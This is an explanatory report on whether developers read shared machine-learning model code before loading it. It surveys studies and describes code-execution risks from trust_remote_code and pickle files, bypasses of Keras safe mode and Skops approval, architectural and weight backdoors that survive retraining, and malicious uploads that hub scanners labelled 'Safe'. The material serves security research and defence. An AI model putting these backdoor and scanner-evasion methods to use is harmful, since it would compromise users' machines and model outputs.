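# Do people inspect third-party model code before running it? What surveys, experiments and usage data show

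## What runs when a shared model is loaded, and what inspecting it means

A third-party model is a trained machine-learning model published by someone other than its user. Developers usually get such models from a model hub, a website where people upload models for others to download. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues examined five hubs. The largest of these, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

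Loading a shared model can run its publisher's code on the user's own computer, so the obvious precaution is to inspect the model first. Inspection means that a person reads the model's code or examines the file that stores its learned numbers. It is hard to find out how many people do this, partly because a model has several parts to inspect and partly because people use the word "check" to mean different things.

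### What a download contains

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The model code is the program that defines the model's structure and how the weights are loaded and used. According to Hugging Face's official guide, *Loading models*, a configuration file records attributes such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and a modeling file defines the layers and the mathematics inside each one. Together they build a model with random weights, which gives no useful output until the trained weights replace the random ones.

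Most model downloads contain no Python files that the user's machine has to run, because the user has already installed transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, which includes code for the common architectures. A model with a new architecture, such as one that encodes the position of words in a new way, needs new code. Siddiq and colleagues point out that without the publisher's Python files, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Only a small minority of hub models need such files, but some famous ones have shipped with them.

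A download can also contain code in files that appear to hold only numbers, because some formats for storing weights can include instructions that run when a program opens the file.

### One loading call, step by step

Siddiq and colleagues illustrate the process with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In their example, a user calls the `pipeline` function, specifying text generation, the DeepSeek-R1 repository and `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets Python files from the repository run on the user's machine. A duplicate of the repository on Hugging Face shows which files are involved.

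1. The library downloads `config.json`, a 67-line text file of settings, none of which runs. Among them is an entry called `auto_map`, which names two Python files, `configuration_deepseek.py` and `modeling_deepseek.py`, and the parts of them that the library should use.
2. The library downloads the configuration file and imports it. Importing a Python file executes it from top to bottom, so this is the first moment at which the publisher's code runs. DeepSeek's file is harmless: 199 lines, about half of them documentation, that store settings.
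3. The library imports the modeling file in the same way and uses it to build the network, with 61 layers.
4. The library fills the network with the weights, which it reads from 163 separate files.
5. The user types a question (in the example, "Who are you?"), and the model code runs again to compute the answer, as it will for every later question.

The publisher's code has therefore run before the user has asked the model anything. Siddiq and colleagues write that it runs with "full system privileges" or, more exactly, with the same privileges as any other local Python process. The code therefore has the user's own permissions, so if the user can open a folder of private keys or a file of cloud passwords, the code can too.

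The setting is off by default. Hugging Face, which makes the library, advises in its official reference for these functions, *Auto Classes*, turning it on only "for repositories you trust and in which you have read the code".

By default the library fetches the newest version of a repository, and the publisher can change the files after someone has read them. Hugging Face therefore recommends pinning a revision, which means naming one fixed version by the identifier of its commit (a saved state of the repository). The need for outside code can also disappear. DeepSeek's original notes warned that transformers did not yet support R1 directly, but Hugging Face now lists R1's model type among the library's own, so a user with a recent version can presumably leave the setting off. The setting has also had faults. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*,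 reported a flaw that let a malicious model run code with the setting off. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, described versions that saved a repository's file to disk before asking for consent, though the file did not run if the user declined.

### Storage formats and their settings

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to named functions. Python provides the `__reduce__` method so that objects that need special treatment when rebuilt can specify such a call. An attacker can use it to call a function that runs a system command. The command runs when the victim loads the file, even if they never use the model. PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning frameworks, has traditionally saved model weights with pickle.

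Safetensors is a newer format that holds only arrays of numbers and a header with their names and shapes, so the file contains nothing to execute. The transformers library loads the safetensors version of the weights when a repository has one. DeepSeek-R1's 163 weight files are all in this format, but that doesn't limit what the code in `modeling_deepseek.py` can do, so a user can't conclude from a "safetensors" label on a repository that the model is safe to load.

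PyTorch also has a setting, `weights_only=True`, that keeps pickle but makes it less dangerous. As Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, PyTorch then reads the file with a restricted reader that accepts arrays of numbers and simple data types and blocks all imports during loading. This loads only the numbers, so the user needs separate code to build the network they go into. That code may be the user's own or come from an established library, but for an unusual architecture it may well come from the same stranger who published the weights. In that case the user still runs the stranger's code, but from a different file. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem".

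Keras, another framework, instead saves a whole model in one archive, including a text description of the architecture. One kind of building block, the Lambda layer, can contain arbitrary Python code, which Keras stores in compiled form. By default, Keras uses `safe_mode=True` and refuses to load such code. With `safe_mode=False`, the code can run when the model is loaded. Digregorio and colleagues found several ways to bypass safe mode.

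### Three threats, and what reading the code can reveal

The crudest attack is a malicious payload, which is code that steals files, records keystrokes or opens a connection for the attacker to type commands. The attacker wants arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program with the user's permissions. The model only carries the payload, so it may still work normally. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways to deliver the payload. The attacker may copy a harmless model, add the payload and publish the result as an improved version. They may take over a respected publisher's account and change a model that people already use. Or they may tamper with the files during download or in the copy cached on the user's machine.

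Reading the model code can reveal an attack, because a file that defines the layers of a neural network has little reason to contact an outside server or start a command line. But an attacker can disguise the payload, and someone who opens only the Python files will miss a payload inside a pickle. Even a perfect reader can miss an attack that uses the third route, because the file on the hub's website is clean and the copy that runs has been altered.

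An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker writes into a model's structure and that a particular input triggers. It corrupts the model's answers but does not affect the user's computer. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 research review by Childress, Collyer and Knapp, describes a typical design in which an extra branch runs beside the normal path through the network. On ordinary inputs the branch outputs zero and changes nothing. When the trigger appears, such as a small checkerboard pattern in an image, the branch replaces the normal result with the answer the attacker chose. Some backdoors can also leak one user's output to another when a server processes their requests in the same batch.

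The branch is part of the model's structure, so retraining doesn't remove it. Childress and colleagues report an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset all the weights of a backdoored image model and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked on 96.2% of attempts, compared with less than 2% for a conventional backdoor stored in the weights.

Reading the code can in principle reveal this kind of backdoor, since the branch has to appear somewhere in the definition of the network. But the branch is much less conspicuous than a payload that steals passwords or contacts an outside server, because it is just more arithmetic in a file full of arithmetic. The reader has to understand the architecture well enough to ask why that arithmetic is there. An attacker can also spread the trigger over several layers, so that no single piece looks wrong. And if the attacker has tampered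 with a compiler or an export tool, which turns the readable code into the form that runs, the backdoor may be absent from the readable code.

The remaining threat is a backdoor in the learned weights. An attacker can create one by adding doctored examples to the training data or by altering the weights after training. Researchers often treat these as separate kinds of attack, but both leave the person who downloads the model with weights that make it misbehave when the input contains a trigger. Reading the code won't reveal the backdoor, because the model's structure is ordinary and the code contains nothing malicious.

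Examining the weights directly is not much of a substitute. The Hugging Face page for one of R1's weight files, *DeepSeek-R1 / model-00008-of-000163.safetensors*, lists its size as 4.3 GB and notes that it is too big to display. At that size, all 163 files would total roughly 700 GB. The modeling file in yujiepan's test copy of the related model DeepSeek-V3.1 is 76.2 kB, perhaps two thousand lines, which is tedious but possible to read. Childress and colleagues also cite a result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can plant some backdoors so that no practical computation can tell the altered weights from clean ones, even with full access to the model. Many cruder backdoors do leave traces, and existing defences catch some of them.

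### What "I check it" can mean

A developer who tells a survey that they check third-party models before running them may have read the model code. Hugging Face asks users to do this, and it is the only one of the usual checks aimed directly at the Python files that `trust_remote_code` allows to run.

The person may instead have examined the weight file, for instance by checking its format or listing what it would import when opened. Some tools include this step, such as Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. It lists any components of a file that aren't trusted by default, and the user has to approve them before the file will load. Examining the weight file can expose a payload stored in it, but doesn't cover any separate model code.

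Or the person may have run a scanner, a program that checks model files for known dangerous content, or seen that the hub had run one. This is automated scanning, not inspection, because nobody has read the code or files. As of October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found that Hugging Face scanned every upload with several tools, while OpenCSG, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub documented no automated scanning. At OpenMMLab, a small collection, the maintainers reviewed contributions themselves. Scanners mostly check stored model files. When Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on repositories with custom code, they flagged nothing in the Python code that runs on loading. The researchers attributed this to what the tools are built to examine, not to the code being safe.

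Finally, the person may have looked at who published the model and how many people had downloaded it. This quick check has some value, because a well-known laboratory has more to lose than an anonymous account. But a verified badge on Hugging Face only confirms an organisation's identity and involves no audit of its code. The badge also doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the trusted account.

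All four developers can answer "yes" honestly, and only the first two have inspected anything.

### Stated and observed practice

Stated practice is what people say they do. Surveys and interviews record it, and they are the only practical way to learn about motives or about habits that leave no trace. Even honest answers can be wrong, because people may describe what they usually intend to do or what they think a careful professional would do. They may also be mistaken about what happened on their own machine. In the online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, many users believed that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load descriptive information about a model. Someone who believes this could regularly run strangers' code and report that they never do.

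Observed practice is what people do, as shown by records of their code or actions. Public code shows, for example, whether a developer turned on `trust_remote_code` and whether they pinned a revision. Such records don't depend on memory or on a wish to look careful, but they are only indirect evidence of inspection, because a developer who read the whole modeling file can leave the same line in their program as one who never opened it. Pinning is slightly better evidence, because someone who has read one version has a reason to keep to it, though people also pin versions just to stop their software from breaking. Researchers can get closer with experiments in which they give people code with something planted in it and record whether they notice, but the participants know they are being studied.

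## How often people say they review model code and weights

Roughly a third of people who use other people's deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) say they usually read the code, according to a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022). They asked ML researchers, ML practitioners, students and security researchers the same question and published the counts for each group in *LoneNeuron*.

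Liu and colleagues built LoneNeuron, an architectural backdoor that adds a single neuron to an image model using seven lines of code. An attack like this can spread only if users don't read the code or don't see anything wrong with those lines. The researchers thought it was too optimistic to assume that code inspection would catch such backdoors, and they ran the survey to find out how many users inspect the code at all. A low number would support their argument, which is a good reason to look closely at how they asked.

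### The question and the people who answered it

The questionnaire has four questions. The first three cover the respondent's expertise, where they get their models and how often they use models from the internet or from third parties. The fourth begins "With a deep learning model obtained from the Internet or third-party, I usually" and offers seven boxes, of which people can tick as many as they like:

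- adopt it without verification
- validate its accuracy with a dataset
- visualise the model
- check it with an off-the-shelf scanning tool
- manually examine the code
- fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data
- prune it, which means removing parts of the network

Liu and colleagues collected answers for five months. They found ML researchers who had published at leading conferences on machine learning, AI and computer vision, and security researchers who had published at major security conferences. The practitioners were industrial members of an AI research centre and contributors to ML projects on GitHub who didn't describe themselves as academics or students. The students came from four classes at three research universities, none of which the team taught.

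Liu and colleagues received 400 responses, with 199 from ML researchers, 91 from practitioners, 75 from students and 35 from security researchers. The percentages exclude the 24 people who had never used a third-party model. The table shows the answers of the other 376 by group, with all groups combined in the last column.

| "I usually..." | ML researchers (186) | Practitioners (87) | Students (72) | Security researchers (31) | All (376) |
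|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| manually examine the code | 83 (44.6%) | 19 (21.8%) | 14 (19.4%) | 17 (54.8%) | 133 (35.4%) |
| validate accuracy | 137 (73.7%) | 54 (62.1%) | 37 (51.4%) | 21 (67.7%) | 249 (66.2%) |
| visualise the model | 41 (22.0%) | 15 (17.2%) | 12 (16.7%) | 4 (12.9%) | 72 (19.1%) |
| use a scanning tool | 17 (9.1%) | 6 (6.9%) | 5 (6.9%) | 3 (9.7%) | 31 (8.2%) |
| adopt without verification | 41 (22.0%) | 24 (27.6%) | 33 (45.8%) | 11 (35.5%) | 109 (29.0%) |

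In every group, more people test a model's accuracy than read its code, by almost three to one among practitioners. An accuracy test offers little protection, because the user has to run the model's code first and a well-made backdoor doesn't affect the score. The LoneNeuron backdoor, for example, didn't reduce the accuracy of the models Liu and colleagues put it in.

The security researchers were the most likely to read the code, yet 11 of the 31 said that they usually adopt a model without verification, a larger share than among the ML researchers. If nobody ticked both boxes, only three security researchers ticked neither, compared with 44 of the 87 practitioners. The typical practitioner in this survey therefore checks a new model in some way before relying on it, but doesn't read the code.

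"Manually examine the code" could mean studying every line of the file that defines the network, or glancing at the example script to see how to call it. Liu and colleagues didn't ask whether people read the code before running it for the first time. In the body of the paper, they also write that respondents "would manually inspect" the source code, which sounds like a prediction, although the question was about what people usually do.

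### Nobody asked about weights

Liu and colleagues describe a model as having two components, code and weights, but the survey has a separate answer option only for code, so a respondent who inspects the weight file has no obvious answer to choose.

The scanning option comes closest to reviewing code or weights, and only 31 of 376 people ticked it. But the scanning is automated, and the option covers both tools that look for dangerous instructions in a file and tools that look for backdoors in the learned weights. The survey's examples of visualising a model are Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer, and TensorBoard, which can draw the structure of a network. Such a drawing might reveal a strange extra branch. Neither tool is meant to find a payload hidden in a weight file, and the user would normally have loaded the file before using either one.

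So the survey gives no rate of weight inspection for any of the four groups. The rate could be higher than the 8% who use scanning tools, because a person can examine a weight file without one. A newer survey by Digregorio and colleagues doesn't give a rate either, since they asked 62 people how comfortable they felt loading models, not how often they checked them.

### How far the groups differ

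The 54.8% figure for security researchers is a rough estimate because it represents only 17 of 31 people. The 95% confidence interval is 37% to 72% using the standard normal approximation, or 38% to 71% using Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. Both intervals extend below 50%, so the data don't establish that most security researchers read the code.

Liu and colleagues gave margins of error only for their two larger groups, 7 points for ML researchers and 10 for practitioners. The published counts allow a direct comparison between groups:

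- Security researchers read code more often than ML researchers by 10 points, with a 95% interval from 9 points less to 29 points more. That difference could easily be chance.
- Practitioners and students are 2 points apart, with an interval of roughly 13 points either way. The survey can't separate them.
- ML researchers read code more often than practitioners by 23 points, with an interval from 12 to 34. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size less than once in a thousand surveys.

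Among the people Liu and colleagues recruited, the clearest division is between conference paper authors and everyone else. Of the paper authors, 46% (100 of 217) said they usually read the code, compared with 21% (33 of 159) of the practitioners and students. Working in security may also make people more likely to read the code, but the sample is too small to show it.

These calculations treat the respondents as random samples of their groups, which they weren't. Liu and colleagues report how many people answered but not how many they invited, so the response rate is unknown. People who already worry about model security may have been more likely to answer. The 75 students came from only four classes, and classmates with the same teacher and exercises may have picked up the same habits.

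Recruitment alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between ML researchers and practitioners. If both groups really read code at the rate the practitioners reported, the published numbers would require ML researchers who read code to be almost three times as likely to answer the invitation as those who don't, with no such tendency among practitioners. A smaller difference in response rates, combined with some exaggeration, could still account for a good part of the gap.

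The groups may also read code for different reasons. ML researchers often download a model to change it, which requires understanding the code. The answers fit this explanation, since 66% of the ML researchers fine-tune the models they download and 21% prune them, compared with 52% and 11% of the practitioners. Someone who reads a file to modify it may happen to find a backdoor but isn't looking for one. The explanation fits the security researchers less well because only 35% of them fine-tune. Skill is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues asked about expertise, but their results table breaks the answers down only by group.

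### The figure of 64%

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) cite the survey in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, writing that an average of more than 64% of participants "admitted to using external code without manually inspecting the code". They use the figure to support an assumption behind their attack, in which a malicious provider supplies training code that makes a model reveal whose data it was trained on. The attack works only if the victim doesn't notice what the code does.

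The arithmetic is right, since 243 of the 376 users didn't tick the box for examining code, but "admitted" is a little strong for leaving a box empty. The average also depends on whom Liu and colleagues recruited. Half of the respondents are ML researchers, who read code more than twice as often as practitioners do.

Chen and Pattabiraman's attack targets users who aren't experts, so the answers from practitioners and students are more relevant. In those two groups, 126 of 159 people (79%) didn't say that they usually examine the code, which makes the case stronger than the citation suggests. But the evidence matches the subject less well, because Liu and colleagues asked about finished models, whereas Chen and Pattabiraman are concerned with code that people use to train their own models, and people might well treat the two differently.

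### How much practitioners rely on outside models and code

A low rate of code reading matters more if people depend heavily on outside models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) measured that dependence in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 industrial practitioners from April to July 2023. They recruited unpaid participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities for people who work with AI. They wanted to know whether the attacks that academics study could happen in real companies, so most of their questions concern who has access to a company's data and models.

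Respondents could give several answers about what code they use to develop their models. Of these respondents, 90.5% said they use code they wrote themselves, 88.8% open-source code, and 36.5% proprietary products. Another question was "Do you use pre-trained third-party models", which the questionnaire defined as models not trained on the respondent's own data. The possible answers were yes, yes with fine-tuning, yes but only during development, and no. Almost half (48.1%) said they fine-tune such models, and 24.3% said they use none.

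Neither question was about review, so a company that studies every file of a downloaded model would give the same answers as one that studies none. The researchers note that it might be worth finding out whether companies use safeguards such as hash codes, short fingerprints that reveal whether someone has altered a file. The survey does show that nearly all of these practitioners used outside code in 2023 and that outside models were common.

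The two surveys asked slightly different questions about third-party models, so their very different results can both be true of the same people. Grosse and colleagues told people who worked on several projects to answer for just one, and a quarter of the practitioners in their 2023 survey used no third-party models. Liu and colleagues counted anyone who had ever used a third-party model, and only 4 of the 91 practitioners who answered never had.

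Grosse and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between security experience and the use of pre-trained models. They ran 56 such tests and set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed a modest link. Still, their data don't support the idea that practitioners with a security background protect themselves by avoiding other people's models.

The sample leans towards Europe and North America and includes only English speakers. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 points. The answers are more than three years old, and the habits of companies that build on AI may have changed since.

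### A baseline from ordinary software

Developers in every field run code written by strangers, so low rates of review might have nothing to do with machine learning. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) provides a comparison from Rust, a programming language whose users share code as packages on a public site called Crates.io. A package that a project uses is called a dependency, and every update to it brings in new code from the package's authors.

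The researchers took 1,644 packages, consisting of the most downloaded packages and their dependencies, and identified 6,949 developers who had written or reviewed code for them. They sent the survey to 1,995 of these developers, choosing people who had worked with at least five others, and 285 responded (14.3%). Respondents rated the statement "I review the incoming upstream code changes before adding/updating a package" on a five-point scale from "always" to "never". About 68 people, or 24%, chose "always" or "often" (95% interval 19% to 29%).

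This is almost the same as the 21.8% of ML practitioners who said they usually examine model code, and the two-point gap is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size. On this evidence, ML practitioners are about as careful as experienced programmers elsewhere, while the ML researchers and security researchers report being considerably more careful.

The comparison is loose because the Rust developers rated how often they do something, while the ML practitioners ticked a box if they usually do it. The Rust question also covers every update to every dependency, of which a project can have many. Downloading a model is more often a single decision, which should make review easier. Several Rust developers commented that they take more care when they first add a package than when they update it. A question about first use alone would probably have produced a higher rate for Rust, making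 the ML practitioners look worse by comparison.

The Rust developers are also a select group. All had contributed to popular packages or their dependencies, and Hamer and colleagues chose Rust partly because its community has built tools for using packages safely. Developers who only use packages might review less.

Their comments also suggest what they meant by "review". The most common description, in 44 responses, was skimming the changes for anything important, for instance by reading the changelog, a plain-language summary of what is new in a version. A malicious author can leave harmful changes out of the changelog, so reading it is no defence against them. If ML practitioners use "examine" as loosely, fewer than 21.8% read model code closely.

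Users of ordinary packages can at least hope that someone else has reviewed the code. Hamer and colleagues found that a second developer had reviewed 53% of the changes made to the packages in their study over two years. The figure, which comes from project records, covers leading packages, so it is weak evidence about the average one. They also cite earlier research that found that only 11% of package updates consist entirely of reviewed code.

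### How reliable the answers are

Surveys about habits rely on fallible memory, and the Rust study includes a test of it. Hamer and colleagues showed each respondent ten names from the community and asked how well they knew each person. In 736 cases, GitHub records showed that the respondent had reviewed the other person's work, or the reverse, within the past few years. Respondents said they had worked directly with the person in only 214 of these cases (29%), and in 87 (12%) they said they had never heard of the person.

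These respondents were active, experienced developers answering a factual question about their own work, and their answers often didn't match the record. Still, people may know their own routines, such as whether they read code, better than they know the names of everyone they have dealt with online.

People also misread questions. Hamer and colleagues asked how carefully respondents would review changes from particular contributors to a dependency. Some evidently answered as if the changes were going into their own projects, where a maintainer is expected to check each line, and 36 explained that they would review every line whoever wrote it. The researchers kept these answers. In a survey about models, practitioners asked whether they "examine the code" may similarly think of the code they write around a model, which they look at all the time.

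Questions about how well people would spot an attack seem to produce even less useful answers. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack on their AI systems. The answers spread evenly around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to analyse.

Liu and colleagues made the survey anonymous and collected no personal details, which reduced the pressure to appear careful. This seems to have worked to some extent, since 109 of 376 people said they adopt models without any verification.

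Security researchers probably feel the most pressure to exaggerate, because they would be embarrassed to admit to ignoring the advice they give others. If just 4 of the 17 who ticked the box don't really read the code, the group's rate drops to 42%, below that of the ML researchers. Exaggeration is less likely to explain the larger gap between ML researchers and practitioners. Even if every practitioner told the truth, about 42 of the 83 ML researchers who ticked the box would have to be exaggerating to bring their group down to the practitioners' rate.

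The survey can also undercount people who review code, because respondents can skip a box that applies to them, especially if they read the code of some models but not others and aren't sure whether that counts as "usually". Liu and colleagues didn't check answers against records of what people had done, so the size of the errors in either direction is unknown.

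## How security settings and hub scanning change people's stated comfort

People who don't read model code may trust other protections, such as a setting in the loading function or a scan by the hub. Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano surveyed people about how comfortable they would feel loading shared models with and without such protections. They also tried to break those protections in the same paper, which they presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

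The researchers recruited participants through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies. They didn't tell anyone that the study was about security, so that any worries people reported would be unprompted. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers only the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, 9 in cybersecurity, and 11 in related areas such as data science and robotics. On average, they rated their machine learning expertise at 3.47 out of 5.

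### One word in a line of code

Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they were with four short Python scripts that load a shared model. Two scripts used Keras and differed only in whether `safe_mode`, which is meant to block code hidden in the file, was set to `True` or `False`. The other two used PyTorch, with `weights_only` set to `True` in one and `False` in the other. For the `True` version, the researchers explained that the user would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing code that someone else had shared. They also recorded how many participants were concerned about arbitrary code execution.

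| Script | Average comfort (1 to 10) | Concerned about code execution (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

At least 36 of the 53 people must have stopped worrying about code execution in Keras when the security setting changed from `False` to `True`. Their comfort ratings, which had varied widely, also became mostly high.

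PyTorch's setting had a smaller effect. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the separately supplied model definition as an extra risk, which it is. But three quarters of participants weren't concerned about code execution even after reading that they might have to import shared code.

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether such shifts in ratings could be due to chance. The test compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people are more nervous than others. If four people's ratings changed by +5, +3, +2 and −1, the changes would get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of size, so the increases would total 9 points and the decrease 1. If the setting made no difference, the two totals would usually be close, and the test calculates how often chance would make them at least this uneven. With only four people, that would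 happen a quarter of the time, so these ratings would be weak evidence that the setting mattered.

An effect size measures how strong the shift is, not whether chance could explain it. One common version for this test divides the difference between the two totals by their sum, giving 0.8 in the example. A value of 1 would mean that everyone whose rating changed became more comfortable. A tiny but consistent shift can produce a high value, so the change in points matters too. Average comfort rose by 3.3 points for Keras and 1.1 for PyTorch.

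The numbers of worried people provide a separate check. The totals don't show how many people became more worried when the setting was on. But even if that number were as high as the totals allow, chance would produce a drop as large as the Keras one in fewer than one in a million surveys, and a drop as large as the PyTorch one in about 3% of surveys. Both settings therefore almost certainly changed how these people answered.

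### What the names suggest

Either setting carries the same danger at `False`, but 44 people worried about it for Keras and only 28 for PyTorch. So at least 16 people saw the danger in the Keras script but missed it, or minded it less, in the PyTorch one.

Digregorio and colleagues think that the names are partly responsible. Turning off something called "safe mode" sounds reckless, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. When both settings are on, the pattern reverses and people are more comfortable with Keras than with PyTorch. Their explanation is plausible, but the survey can't isolate the effect of the names because the scripts also use different frameworks. Participants who use PyTorch every day may have been more comfortable with it because it was familiar. A better test would show everyone the same script and change only the name of the setting.

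Showing people both versions of a script also makes the setting hard to miss, and may make them think their ratings should differ. In everyday work, a developer may never type `safe_mode`, since it is on by default. None of the four scripts left the setting out, so the survey didn't measure how comfortable people are with the plain loading call.

### Who stayed worried

Four of the eight people who still worried about code execution with `safe_mode=True` were from cybersecurity. That is 4 of the 9 cybersecurity participants (44%), compared with 4 of the 44 others (9%). These rates are calculated from the published totals, not from individual answers.

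The groups are so small that the 95% Wilson intervals run from 19% to 73% for the cybersecurity group and from 4% to 21% for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. If one of the four worried cybersecurity participants had answered differently, that figure would rise to about 9%. So the survey gives some evidence that security specialists are harder to reassure, but a few different participants could easily have changed the result. Liu and colleagues' survey had the same weakness.

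At most nine of the 44 people who worried about `safe_mode=False` were cybersecurity participants, so at least 35 of the 44 participants from other fields also worried. Most participants from other fields recognised that loading a model could run someone else's code, at least when the script contained a hint, and then accepted the setting as a solution. Teaching these people that models can contain code would repeat what they already know.

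### Six flaws behind the reassuring settings

Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of Keras and Skops, the library that asks users to approve unfamiliar components before it loads a scikit-learn model. They found three previously unknown flaws in each library, all of which could let a malicious model run code on the user's machine. Before this work, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE, listed no flaws in Keras's safe mode.

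Two of the Keras flaws were in the way the library rebuilds a network from its text description. An attacker could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras would call the function while loading the model. Keras 3.9 fixed this by allowing files to refer only to a short list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. The researchers then got around this restriction by using functions inside the trusted modules, including one that could turn off safe mode partway through loading. The developers added stricter checks and blocked the functions involved. The second flaw has two CVE numbers, and GitLab lists version 3.11.0 as the fix for one of them.

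The remaining Keras flaw required much less ingenuity. When a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format with `safe_mode=True`, Keras ignored the setting without warning. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* describes the result as "a false sense of security". The documentation said that the setting applied only to the newer format, but a user who hadn't read that sentence had no way of noticing that Keras had ignored it.

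Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, initially declined to fix the flaw and told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The team said it wasn't speaking for the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by extending safe mode to the older format. So people responsible for the same software disagreed about whether users should rely on a setting that had raised average comfort to 7.8 out of 10.

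The Skops flaws matter even more for inspection, because the user's approval is part of the protection. In two of the flaws, the name that Skops checked could differ from what it ran, so an attacker could show the user a harmless name while the file called something dangerous. Even a user who carefully reviewed every item could have approved the attack. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws. In the third, a function that produces a model's documentation page could silently fall back on a loader based on pickle. Users now see a warning about the risk and have to confirm first.

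These fixes protect only people who install them, and researchers have kept finding flaws. MITRE's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes another way for a malicious model to run code in Keras versions before 3.13.2, even with safe mode on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026) covers a flaw in version 3.14.0 that affects developers who rebuild a model through certain other functions without explicitly turning safe mode on.

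PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting has also had security flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a malicious file could run commands despite the setting in versions up to 2.5.1. A later flaw, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0 according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), let a file corrupt memory and potentially run code. The participants who stayed worried about `weights_only=True` therefore had a good reason besides the separately supplied code.

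### Two malicious files marked "Safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also asked whether loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which uses several security tools, would make participants more comfortable. Of the 53 participants, 39 agreed (73.6%, 95% interval 60% to 84%). The researchers interpret this as an effect of the scanning, but a well-known hub may also be reassuring because of its reputation or because so many other people use it. The survey can't separate these reasons because participants answered one direct question and didn't rate the same hub with and without scanners.

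The researchers then tested the scanners, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading a working, undisguised attack for each of the six flaws. The CVE entries had been public for several weeks, so the scanners' developers had had time to respond. For comparison, the researchers also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer (which can hold Python code), a malicious one, or none.

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to share models, but it labeled the two attacks on Skops's approval list "Safe". Hugging Face's overall label follows the most severe verdict from four scanners, none of which supported the Skops format. The scanners reported this misleadingly. JFrog's returned "not a model", and Protect AI's returned "No issue", the same result it gives for a file it has checked and found clean.

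At least one scanner flagged each of the other four attacks. Combining the results was useful because only Protect AI caught the attack that passed off an ordinary function as a layer. Picklescan, which looks for dangerous pickle files, relied on file extensions and missed a malicious pickle whose extension it didn't associate with the format. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, found nothing in any file. Its developer, Cisco, now advertises detection of malicious code in common model formats, including `.pt` and `.pkl` files, so ClamAV might do better on some of these files today.

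The scanners also raised false alarms. Both JFrog and Protect AI flagged Keras models whose Lambda layer did nothing, and JFrog reported malicious code that wasn't there. Digregorio and colleagues point out that users who see many such warnings may learn to ignore them. Either a "Safe" or an "Unsafe" label could be wrong, and a user would have to open the file to find out.

Six attacks are far too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, especially since the researchers built them around flaws they had just discovered. But they show that a file could be labeled "Safe" even when no scanner had analyzed it correctly.

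### Whether the comfort was misplaced

`safe_mode=True` does block the simplest attack on a current Keras model, and a restricted loader is better than an unrestricted one, so it would be unfair to conclude that the participants were fooled. Someone who raises their rating from 4 to 8 may be comparing the two correctly without believing that the file is safe. The documentation also encouraged participants' confidence by mentioning arbitrary code execution only as a danger of turning safe mode off.

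The fall in concern about code execution is harder to defend, because the researchers showed that an attacker could still run code with safe mode on, yet 45 of the 53 people had no such concern. Some of the 45 may have considered an attack possible but too unlikely to mention. The scripts were also hypothetical, with nothing at stake, and people may have pictured different publishers. A rating of 8 would be sensible for someone who pictured a colleague's model but rash for someone who pictured one from an anonymous account.

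Digregorio and colleagues describe their findings as "indicative rather than representative", which is appropriate for a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. The share of people who feel reassured by a hub could be quite different among developers in general. The shift in ratings between two versions of a script is more reliable, because the same people rated both. An unusual sample would distort that shift only if its members reacted unusually to the setting.

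None of the published results links comfort to inspection. A developer who trusts safe mode may see no reason to open the files, which would help explain why so few practitioners say they read model code. But another might rate their comfort with the same script at 8 because they always read code before running it.

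## Why people skip the review: interviews and forum discussions

Engineers who reuse models from Hugging Face worry mainly about whether a model will work. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 of them for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), asking how they choose models and what problems they run into. Ten complained about missing information, such as details of the training data, and nine said that models often don't perform as advertised. Three mentioned security or privacy risks.

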